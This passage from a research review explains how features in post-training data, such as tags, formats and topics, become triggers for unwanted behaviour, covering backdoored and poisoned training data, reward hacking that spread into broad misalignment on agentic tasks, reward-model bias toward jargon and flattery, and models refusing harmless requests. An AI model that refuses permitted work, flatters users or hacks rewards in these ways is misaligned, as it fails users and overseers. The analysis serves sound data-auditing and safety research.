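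Tülu 3 also writes unrequested code in response to formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. To find such links, Murray and colleagues retrieve the 1,000 training replies most similar to an unwanted one and count how often each feature appears in their prompts. For unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 prompts had very formal vocabulary. This method resembles the Cell A strategy because it doesn't count formal prompts whose replies contain no code, so it can suggest a trigger but doesn't measure how well the trigger predicts the behaviour.

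A cue can also be very rare. Only 220 of Tülu 3's training prompts, about 0.02% of the data, are about its own identity, yet the model sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. With so few identity prompts, being asked who made Tülu was probably confounded with being asked who made an AI model, so training did little to teach the model to name Ai2 only when asked about Tülu.

Another cue comes from data-extraction tasks, which have headings such as "Context:" and ask for answers such as "YES" or "No". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions in the same style but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, was barely affected, which suggests the new style did not make the questions much harder.

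### Retraining on altered data

Murray and colleagues trained models on altered versions of the data to test whether it caused these behaviours. One behaviour came from about 250 examples that correct a false claim about an invention. For example, the prompt asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the reply explains that he didn't. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These examples confound the form of the question with the false premise.

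Tülu 3 made this mistake less often after Murray and colleagues removed some of these examples or added questions in the same form with true premises. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The added questions work like contrastive clean data, because they have the same form without the rejection. Removing the rest of coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts used to train the model to challenge users, also made the mistake less common.

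The other experiment nearly supplies the missing test of a partly reliable trigger. In Tülu 3's data, when a maths prompt has two numbered parts, the reply contains "I hope it is correct" 93% of the time. This pattern covers more than 100,000 examples. Murray and colleagues trained a grid of models, varying the number of two-part problems with the phrase and the number without it. How often the models used the phrase changed with both numbers, and they never used it when no training reply contained it. Murray and colleagues conclude that the model learns a probability distribution over the phrase, as expected from training with log loss.

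This is some evidence that a language model's response to a feature can vary by degrees with the feature's reliability. However, the experiment varies only examples that contain the feature, which are the top row of the two-by-two table. The phrase is also harmless and simple to produce, and a broader behaviour such as misalignment might respond differently.

Later training didn't reliably remove the cues' effects. After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Murray and colleagues measured the effects of several cues after each stage and found that some grew and others shrank, with no clear pattern. The cues affected all three model sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but they affected the smallest most consistently.

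Tülu 3 rejected fewer true claims when other conversations came before the question, even if those conversations were themselves rejections. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the question format only where no text preceded it. The absence of earlier conversation may therefore have been part of the trigger.

### Models with private data

Murray and colleagues also searched several commercial models from late 2025 for faults. Their program combines features such as "uses imperative language" into new prompts and uses another language model to score the replies for a chosen fault. It then makes more prompts with the features that produced the worst replies.

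Each search produced 75 prompts. In the search for refusals of harmless requests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini refused every time, but Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 1% of the time. In the search for unnecessary mathematics, no commercial model's rate exceeded 24%. These rates measure how easily the search finds faults, not how often users encounter them. When Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts and collected 100 replies to each version, most types of fault still appeared in tens of per cent of replies, so the faults weren't just accidents of sampling.

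A trigger can be narrow. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. It rejected 2+5=7 in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording or format.

Without the training data, we can't build a two-by-two table for either wording. "Is it correct that" may have preceded more corrections in training, or it may be more available to the model. Unrelated training could also have caused the difference. Users might see fewer of these faults than the tests suggest, because adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models greatly reduced the failure rates.

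### Training topics in a model's weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training data, the weights can offer some clues about that data. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and find the main directions of change in two matrices per layer. They then run ordinary conversations through the model and examine the conversations that produce the most extreme activity along these directions. On models with planted backdoors, the method flagged 56% to 100% of replies to triggered prompts, depending on the backdoor, and about 1% or less of ordinary conversations.

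They applied it to the instruction-tuned versions of three open models. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so they could check the results for that model. This table shows how many of the extreme conversations and how many of OLMo's fine-tuning examples contained each keyword.

| Keyword | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Midjourney" | 83 (1.6%) | 47 (1.0%) | 27 (0.5%) | 337 (0.1%) |
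| "Marketing" | 81 (1.6%) | 39 (0.9%) | 84 (1.6%) | 9,237 (2.8%) |
| "Equation" | 24 (0.5%) | 22 (0.5%) | 57 (1.1%) | 3,925 (1.2%) |

The conversations were mostly requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Zhong and Raghunathan traced this topic in OLMo to ShareGPT, a varied collection of chatbot conversations in OLMo's training data.

In OLMo's training data, marketing is 27 times as common as Midjourney, but the two appear equally often among the extreme conversations. How often a topic appears there therefore doesn't simply follow its frequency in the training data. This may be because Midjourney prompts have an unusual format that the base model had to learn. Midjourney prompts might also be common in the conversations the models were given. Comparing the models controls for the second possibility, since all three were given the same conversations, and Midjourney appeared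 among the extreme ones about three times as often for OLMo as for Llama.

Some of the other findings rest on very few cases. Zhong and Raghunathan infer that Qwen's tuning data included Chinese ideological content, but the Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of Qwen's extreme conversations, compared with 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's. Even a clear trace shows only that fine-tuning changed how the model processes a topic, not which behaviour accompanied the topic in training, so we can't use it to work out how well the topic predicted a behaviour.

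### Surface features in preference models

Preference models, which include the reward models used in reinforcement learning, judge which of several replies is better. Here the feature is a property of the reply, and the outcome is whether the model prefers that reply. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features on four reward models trained on the same public dataset, Skywork. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or excessive agreement, and vagueness.

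In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one reply used list formatting, annotators chose that reply 65.5% of the time. When only one reply contained jargon, they chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Within these pairs, ΔP is 0.31 for lists (0.655 − 0.345) and about 0.09 for jargon (0.544 − 0.456).

Bharadwaj and colleagues then had a language model rewrite replies to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature. The preference models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the training data. The models may not have exaggerated the preference, since a model that had learned the training rate exactly could also reach 89.5%. Reward models commonly learn scores whose difference gives the log odds that a person would choose one reply over the other. To match 65.5%, a list has to add ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, to the score. If two replies differ only in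 the list, the one with the list always scores higher, as it would if a list added only 0.01.

Three people compared the replies in each rewritten pair, and their majority view counted as the human preference. People preferred lists about as often as the reward models did, so the models' preference for lists was not excessive. For jargon, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs and chose the reply with jargon much more often than people did.

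Jargon may get too much weight because it often appears alongside expertise or useful detail in natural replies. Its correlation with human choices was higher in the training data than in the rewritten pairs, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, jargon resembles the colour in Bombari and Mondelli's digit example.

Vagueness is harder to explain. Its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, but the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. If the models had followed the training correlation, they should have agreed with people more often. The models' preference might come from the pre-trained models they were built on, or from a related feature that the researchers did not measure.

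Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models further on altered data. They took pairs in which neither reply had a given feature and rewrote the rejected reply to include it. These new examples make the feature a weaker predictor of the preferred reply. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon, 22.8 for vagueness and 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, because the original models had not favoured these more than people did. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

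This shows that contrary examples can reduce a preference, but not how the preference arose. The rewritten replies were also originally the worse reply in each pair, so they may have differed from the preferred replies in quality as well as in the chosen feature.

### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

Rewards for an accidental feature can change how a released model writes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI first clearly noticed this in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

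A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then found that a reward for the Nerdy style tended to favour replies with creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than other replies to the same problems.

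OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention them.

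The figures for GPT-5.4 imply about 78 times as many mentions per response with the Nerdy prompt as without it. This ratio alone doesn't give ΔP, which also depends on how common the mentions were overall. Training can't explain the whole difference, because the prompt included instructions to use playful language, and users who chose that prompt may have asked different questions.

OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose the rate doubled from 0.01% to 0.02% without the prompt and from 0.78% to 1.56% with it. ΔP would double from 0.0077 to 0.0154, making the habit appear increasingly tied to the prompt, but the prompt's log-odds weight would stay at about 4.4. Measured in log-odds, training therefore gave the prompt almost no additional weight.

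This appears to conflict with the experiments in which clean data confined a behaviour to its trigger, because the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt and so the prompt predicted it perfectly. However, training on ordinary prompts may have done little to teach the model to leave goblins out. If the other rewards did not depend on whether a reply mentioned goblins, replies without them received no higher reward. In supervised fine-tuning, a clean example directly trains the model to give a different reply.

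Reusing the model's outputs may also have spread the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded replies contain creature words, later training includes those replies as examples, and the next model uses the words more readily. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. If some of those examples lacked the Nerdy prompt, they added the behaviour to the bottom row of the table and so lowered the prompt's predictive value. OpenAI does not say how many lacked it.

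The habit could also have spread because a playful mentor is similar to the model's default persona. However, in a small model tested by Zhao and colleagues, goblin mentions taught under a playful-mentor prompt stayed mostly under that prompt. OpenAI's account doesn't settle which explanation is right. It reports how often the reward favoured creature words but not by how much, and a large reward could spread a habit further than a small one even if the prompt predicted both equally well.

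### Misalignment that remained outside chat

In a more serious case, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic training pipeline (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). Dubiński and colleagues recount that these models also became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of just answering a question. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

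We would expect this pattern if the type of task had become a trigger, because the safety data showed good behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks. A simpler explanation is that the safety training didn't generalise to tasks so different from chat, in which case the agentic setting never gained any weight. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Misalignment fell by at least 30% even on agentic tests, so there is no sign that the chat data strengthened a trigger the way the clean number lists did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. However, those lists were mixed in with the poisoned ones, whereas the safety training came afterwards.

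Far more of the behaviour survived than in the insecure-code experiment, where GPT-4o was only rarely misaligned under a coding prompt after later training on ordinary conversations. The tests may explain part of the difference, because the coding prompt only changed the format of ordinary questions, while an agentic test can closely resemble the tasks in which a model learned to hack rewards. Researchers could test whether the setting itself matters by adding examples of good behaviour on agentic tasks to the safety training and measuring how much misalignment remains.

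Inoculation prompts worked better in the same pipeline. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the prompts reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using them to train Claude. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so these figures don't show whether the prompt itself had become a trigger.

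## How to read a post-training dataset for features that may become triggers

The experiments suggest a way to audit a post-training dataset before using it:

1. List candidate features of the prompts, such as system prompts, names, formats, topics and source tags.
2. Mark which examples show the behaviour, or come from a source that might pass it on.
3. Calculate ΔP (the behaviour's rate with the feature minus its rate without it) separately for each kind of task.
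4. Look for empty cells, which are combinations of task and feature with no examples.
5. Judge how available each feature is to the model.
6. Train models on the whole mixture and on parts of it.
7. Test these models with the feature, without it, and with similar features.

Each step has some experimental support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a real post-training dataset. The procedure helps a developer decide which features to test, but it can't establish that a dataset is safe.

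### An example with a source tag

Suppose a developer combines 10,000 conversations from several suppliers. One supplier's conversations all begin with the tag "Batch K7", and the developer wants to know whether the tag could make a model flatter users. Labellers mark each reply as flattering or not.

| | Flattering | Not flattering | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.70 |
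| Untagged | 1,200 | 7,800 | 9,000 | 0.13 |

ΔP is about 0.57, so the tag looks like a strong predictor of flattery. But the picture changes when the developer separates the tasks.

| Task | Flattering with the tag | Flattering without the tag | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 0 |
| Creative writing | 640 of 800 (80%) | no examples | undefined |
| Factual questions | no examples | 0 of 5,000 | undefined |

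The tag makes no difference in coding, although with only 200 tagged examples this estimate could be off by about 6.5 percentage points in either direction. The overall ΔP is 0.57 because most tagged conversations are about creative writing and no untagged ones are. The data doesn't show whether any supplier's replies would flatter people who share a poem or whether this supplier's writers flatter more than others.

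Now suppose the developer adds 2,000 untagged creative-writing conversations, none of them flattering. In creative writing,

ΔP = 640/800 − 0/2,000 = 0.8

Every added conversation is harmless, and the share of flattering replies in the dataset falls from 19% to 15.8%. But a model that might have learned to flatter all creative writers now has evidence for flattering them only when the tag is present. Tests without the tag would probably show less flattery.

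The ridge model gives a rough estimate of this effect. If we count only the creative-writing conversations, assume the new ones match the old ones perfectly, and use the illustrative constants of Clarke and colleagues, the share of the flattery that the model attributes to the tag rises from 3% to 28%. They chose those constants with a first name and a number task in mind, so a tag could behave quite differently.

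ΔP for the whole dataset rises only from 0.57 to 0.59, so a developer who calculated nothing else would miss the change. The coding conversations are evidence against the rule "flatter when the tag is present". A narrower rule, "flatter when the tag is present and the task is creative writing", fits all the data. A trained model might follow either rule, which is a reason to test the tag on several tasks.

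### Why harmless parts can make a harmful mixture

In the number-list experiment, neither the 5,000 poisoned lists nor the clean ones taught Qwen3-8B any German on their own, but training on both created a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues conclude that developers can't always judge whether a subset of training data is harmless without considering the rest. This affects three common ways of checking data.

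Filters are usually applied to one example at a time. Suppose that, before adding the new conversations, the developer runs a filter that removes all 1,200 flattering replies from the untagged coding data but misses the tagged ones, perhaps because their flattery is subtler. This removes 63% of the flattery in the dataset, but it also raises the tag's ΔP from 0 to 0.3 in coding and from 0.57 to 0.7 in the whole dataset. The filter may still be worth using, but the developer should recalculate ΔP afterwards.

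Per-example attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. One way to define the contribution of an example or group of examples is how much the behaviour would decrease if the developer removed it and retrained the model. In the mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean number lists, removing the clean lists reduces the German rate from 72% to 0%. Removing the poisoned lists should do the same, because the data would contain no other source of German. By this definition, each group contributes the entire effect, so their contributions add up to twice the total. Removing a single clean list would change almost nothing, since 99,999 similar ones would remain.

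Attribution also depends on the test prompt. The 2,000 added creative-writing conversations probably reduce flattery on untagged prompts, so they would look beneficial if their effect were measured only there. They could increase flattery on tagged prompts about other tasks, where the model flatters only if it has linked flattery to the tag.

A limit on the percentage of bad examples can also be misleading. A rule that rejected datasets with more than 18% flattering replies would reject the original 10,000 conversations and accept the larger set, where the tag is a better predictor. In the number-list experiment, a training set about 0.5% poisoned could teach German, while an entirely poisoned one did not. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to respond as a Python string.

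The number of bad examples is a better guide than their share of the dataset, as the results of Souly and colleagues also suggest. But the safe number varies between models. Gemma-3-4b-it needed more poisoned number lists than Qwen3-8B did.

### Finding features to check

A developer can list system prompts, tags and formats directly from the dataset, and should also record where each example came from, even if its text contains no tag. Clarke and colleagues predict a risk when several specialised models are distilled into one student. If one teacher has an unwanted trait, its replies could act as poisoned examples, with its subject area as the trigger and the other teachers' replies as clean data. They base this prediction on their experiments and have not tested it in a real distillation pipeline.

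Keyword searches can find some problems. Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, then searched its training data for the name. They found several examples of the assistant refusing to give technical details of the phone. The model had associated refusal with the product instead of with requests for confidential information.

Other features are harder to anticipate. Murray and colleagues trace them with a method called TURF, which retrieves the training replies most similar to an unwanted one. TURF uses two language models to decide which similarities matter. The first writes ten short descriptions of the unwanted reply without being told what is wrong with it. The second is told the fault and chooses the three descriptions that best account for it. When a single model did both jobs, it tended to restate the fault, for example as "didn't follow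 instructions".

TURF counts how many of the retrieved prompts share a feature, and this count partly reflects how common the feature is. For replies that name Ai2 as the creator, the feature "asking who created an AI model" scored only 212 out of 1,000. But if the 212 matches came from different prompts among the 220 in Tülu 3 about the model's identity, 96% of those 220 prompts had such a reply. The developer still needs the other cells of the two-by-two table to calculate ΔP.

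Murray and colleagues demonstrated TURF on individual cases and retrained models to check the causes of two of them. TURF needs an unwanted reply to start from, so it can explain a known fault but can't search a dataset for unknown ones.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method that does not need a known fault. It runs each text through Llama 3.3 70B and records which features of a sparse autoencoder become active. About 61,500 of these features have labels, such as "mentions of dogs". The method then looks for pairs of features that occur together unusually often, and discards obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". It measures the association by normalised pointwise mutual information,

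NPMI = ln[p(x, y)/(p(x)·p(y))] / (−ln p(x, y))

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of texts with each feature, and p(x, y) is the share with both. NPMI is 1 when the features always occur together and 0 when they are independent.

To test the method, the researchers added ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the patterns. A language model asked to list correlations in the same texts found them inconsistently, depending on the order of the texts. In a sample of 10,000 Tülu 3 examples, the method also found the link between maths prompts and "I hope it is correct", which the language model missed. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tülu 3's developers had given to the model that wrote the examples.

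NPMI has the same weakness as ΔP when a developer calculates it over a whole dataset. For the tag and flattery, NPMI is 0.49 before the developer adds the untagged creative-writing conversations and 0.52 afterwards, both below the 0.6 cut-off that the paper uses in one of its tests. Within creative writing, NPMI rises from 0 to 0.85. The initial 0 is misleading because every creative-writing conversation has the tag before the addition. ΔP is undefined in that case, so the developer can at least see that there is an empty cell.

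An autoencoder's features are also an incomplete list of what a model might use. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. A second autoencoder might therefore find candidates that the first one missed.

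### False alarms

If a developer tests thousands of features, some will by chance appear to predict the behaviour. At a significance level of 1%, for example, testing 28,000 words unrelated to the behaviour would produce about 280 false positives.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, developed a stricter test for this purpose. One of their datasets was SNLI, which contains pairs of sentences with three possible labels: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They argued that no single word should reveal the label in such a task, because meaning depends on how words combine. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. If a word reveals nothing, each label should accompany it one third of the time. The test measures the departure from this as

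z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is one third. To allow for the 28,000 words in SNLI, they divided the significance level of 1% by 28,000, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. This sets the threshold for z at about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then needs to have the same label at least 57% of the time to exceed the threshold, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

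Many words in SNLI exceeded the threshold. To find out whether models used them, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a fine-tuned model and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words. For the "implies" label in RTE, a similar but much smaller dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points. They attribute this to RTE's size, but they also used a different model for each dataset. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effects might be different in full sentences.

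A feature can pass the significance test and still be a weak predictor. Two of the highest-scoring words in SNLI were "for" and "to", which are so common that the test can detect even a slight imbalance. A developer should therefore use the test to discard features whose association with the behaviour may be due to chance, then rank the rest by ΔP.

Collecting more data from the same source makes the estimate of a real imbalance more precise but doesn't remove the imbalance. Suppose film reviews with the word "amazing" are initially half positive and half negative, but annotators replace half of the negative ones they come across. Gardner and colleagues show that replacing a share r of the negative reviews raises the positive share to 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds here.

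Post-training data doesn't satisfy the assumption that no simple feature should predict the outcome. For example, the word "translate" should predict a translation. It makes more sense to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the feature in the same task. Someone then has to decide which of the resulting links the model should learn. The number of tests can also be far larger. Pairing each of 61,500 prompt features with each of 61,500 reply features gives about 3.8 billion combinations, so it is useful to search for candidates in one half of the dataset and confirm them in the other.

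### Behaviours that are not visible in the replies

All these methods assume that someone can identify the behaviour in the training examples. If the behaviour is invisible, as in the German teacher's number lists, the developer can label examples by source instead and check whether the source has any unwanted traits. This won't help if the source is unknown or nobody has noticed the trait.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict a dataset's hidden effects before training on it, a task they call Data2Behavior. Their method runs the training examples through the original model and averages the last-token hidden states across examples. It then adds this average, scaled by a factor α, to the hidden states while the original model answers test questions, and uses the resulting change in the answers as the prediction.

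They tested it on data designed to give Qwen3-14B a preference for pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had filtered the data so that it appeared unrelated to these subjects. The table shows how often the model named each one as its favourite.

| Subject | Original model | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
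| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The prediction for Reagan was in the right direction but much too low, and the one for New York City was in the wrong direction. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o predicted nothing in any of the four cases, even though GPT-4o was told that training data could contain hidden signals.

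The method's predictions for unsafe replies were also mixed. It ranked two datasets correctly but overestimated both effects. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions that did not mention safety raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe replies from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.10%. Fine-tuning on instructions that discussed safety topics raised the rate to 41.85%, while the method predicted 47.25%.

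The choice of α makes these results hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and selected the best result, but they also describe this as using the highest value at which the model's answers remained coherent. A developer would have to choose α without knowing the outcome of fine-tuning, so the predictions could be less accurate. But the method takes less computing time than fine-tuning. For pandas and New York City, it took 18% and 27% of the time needed to fine-tune Qwen3-14B.

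The method is also limited for finding triggers because it averages over the whole dataset. In the preference tests, every training set consisted entirely of examples meant to produce the preference, and Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures with normal data. If a developer applied the method to 5,000 poisoned number lists and 100,000 clean ones, the poisoned lists would contribute about 1/21 as much to the average as they would alone. The prediction would probably get weaker, although the actual effect gets stronger. Averaging the examples with and without a suspected trigger separately might work better, but this is untested.

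### Training and testing models

ΔP and the empty cells show what a model could learn from the data, but the model must also be able to pick up the feature. There is no established way to measure the availability of an arbitrary feature in a large language model. A feature is probably more available if it takes up much of the prompt or if the model already associates it with the behaviour. For system prompts, a developer could measure how far the prompt moves the original model's hidden states, as Zhao and colleagues did. But low availability isn't a good reason to ignore a feature, because even the meaningless tag "Deployment: mk-2f" became an effective trigger once the data included clean examples.

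The next step is to fine-tune models and test them. For the tagged conversations, four training sets would be informative.

| Training set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| All 12,000 conversations | Whether the tag becomes a trigger |
| The original 10,000 | Whether the added conversations strengthen the trigger |
| The 1,000 tagged conversations | What the model learns without any contrast |
| All 12,000, with the tags shuffled within each task | Whether the effect depends on the tag or on the supplier's other habits |

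Each model should train for the same number of steps, so that differences in training length don't affect the comparison. Training on a random tenth of the data would save money, but it can miss a trigger that appears in the full run, because a model may need a minimum number of examples to learn one. In the example, a tenth of the data would include only about 64 flattering creative-writing replies.

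Each model then answers the same questions with and without the tag, on tasks from the training data and on some new ones. If a feature is harder to add to a prompt than a tag, the developer can rewrite the prompt. Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 gave very short answers in Malay, so they translated simple English questions such as "How many planets are there in the solar system?" and compared the lengths of the answers.

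The developer should also test similar features, such as "Batch K8" or "K7" alone, because a trained model may respond to more than the exact trigger. In the follow-up to the Tülu 3 search in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, multi-part questions involving a character produced "I hope it is correct" in some coding replies as well as in maths. Including near misses in the training data can make a trigger narrower. In Clarke and colleagues' image classifier, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. They put a white square in the bottom left corner of half the images without the trigger, so that the network couldn't respond to just any white square.

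The developer also needs to sample enough replies. If none of 100 replies is flattering, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The developer should report the results for each question separately, since an average can hide a question that reliably elicits the behaviour.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to correct the bad examples. If the developer rewrote the 640 flattering creative-writing replies, the rate of flattery in that task would be zero with and without the tag. But this works only for behaviour that the labellers can recognise.

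Another option is to standardise source tags by removing them or giving every conversation the same one. Clarke and colleagues propose this for tags and templates that identify the model that wrote an example, but have not tested it. The closest evidence is that the student learned no German from the number lists without the names, but those lists contained no German for it to imitate.

Removing the tag leaves a visible behaviour, such as flattery, in the data. After the developer adds the 2,000 untagged conversations, 23% of all creative-writing replies are flattering, and a model might learn to flatter any creative writer at about that rate. Similarly, training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on ordinary prompts when no trigger separated the advice from other data. Removing the tag may also fail to hide the source, because the supplier's conversations could have a recognisable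 style.

The developer could instead add examples that have the tag but not the behaviour. Adding 2,400 tagged creative-writing conversations without flattery would lower the rate of flattery in tagged conversations from 80% to 20%, and ΔP from 0.8 to 0.2. This remedy is better supported, because similar additions made Tülu 3 reject fewer true claims about inventions and made the reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues rely less on jargon and vagueness.

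Adding harmless creative-writing conversations weakens the link between the tag and flattery if they carry the tag, but strengthens it if they don't. It is difficult to predict how many tagged conversations the developer needs to add, though the experiments of Cruz and colleagues suggest that the number may be larger when the feature the model should use instead of the tag is hard to extract.

Developers can also create new examples by making small edits to existing ones. Gardner and colleagues calculated that these edits remove imbalances between words and labels if they change the correct label about half the time, whichever word they affect. They checked this on two datasets that people had already edited. In BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and the imbalances for almost all words in the edited questions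 were within the range expected by chance. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many imbalances as the originals.

This comparison covers only the datasets, not models trained on them. The derivation also assumes that edits to different words are independent, which is unrealistic when people edit text. Gardner and colleagues warn that editors can introduce new patterns. For example, if one writer produced all 2,400 new tagged conversations, a model could learn to recognise that writer's style and still flatter users when the tag appears without that style. The developer would need to recalculate ΔP for the new dataset and include the writer's habits among the candidate features.
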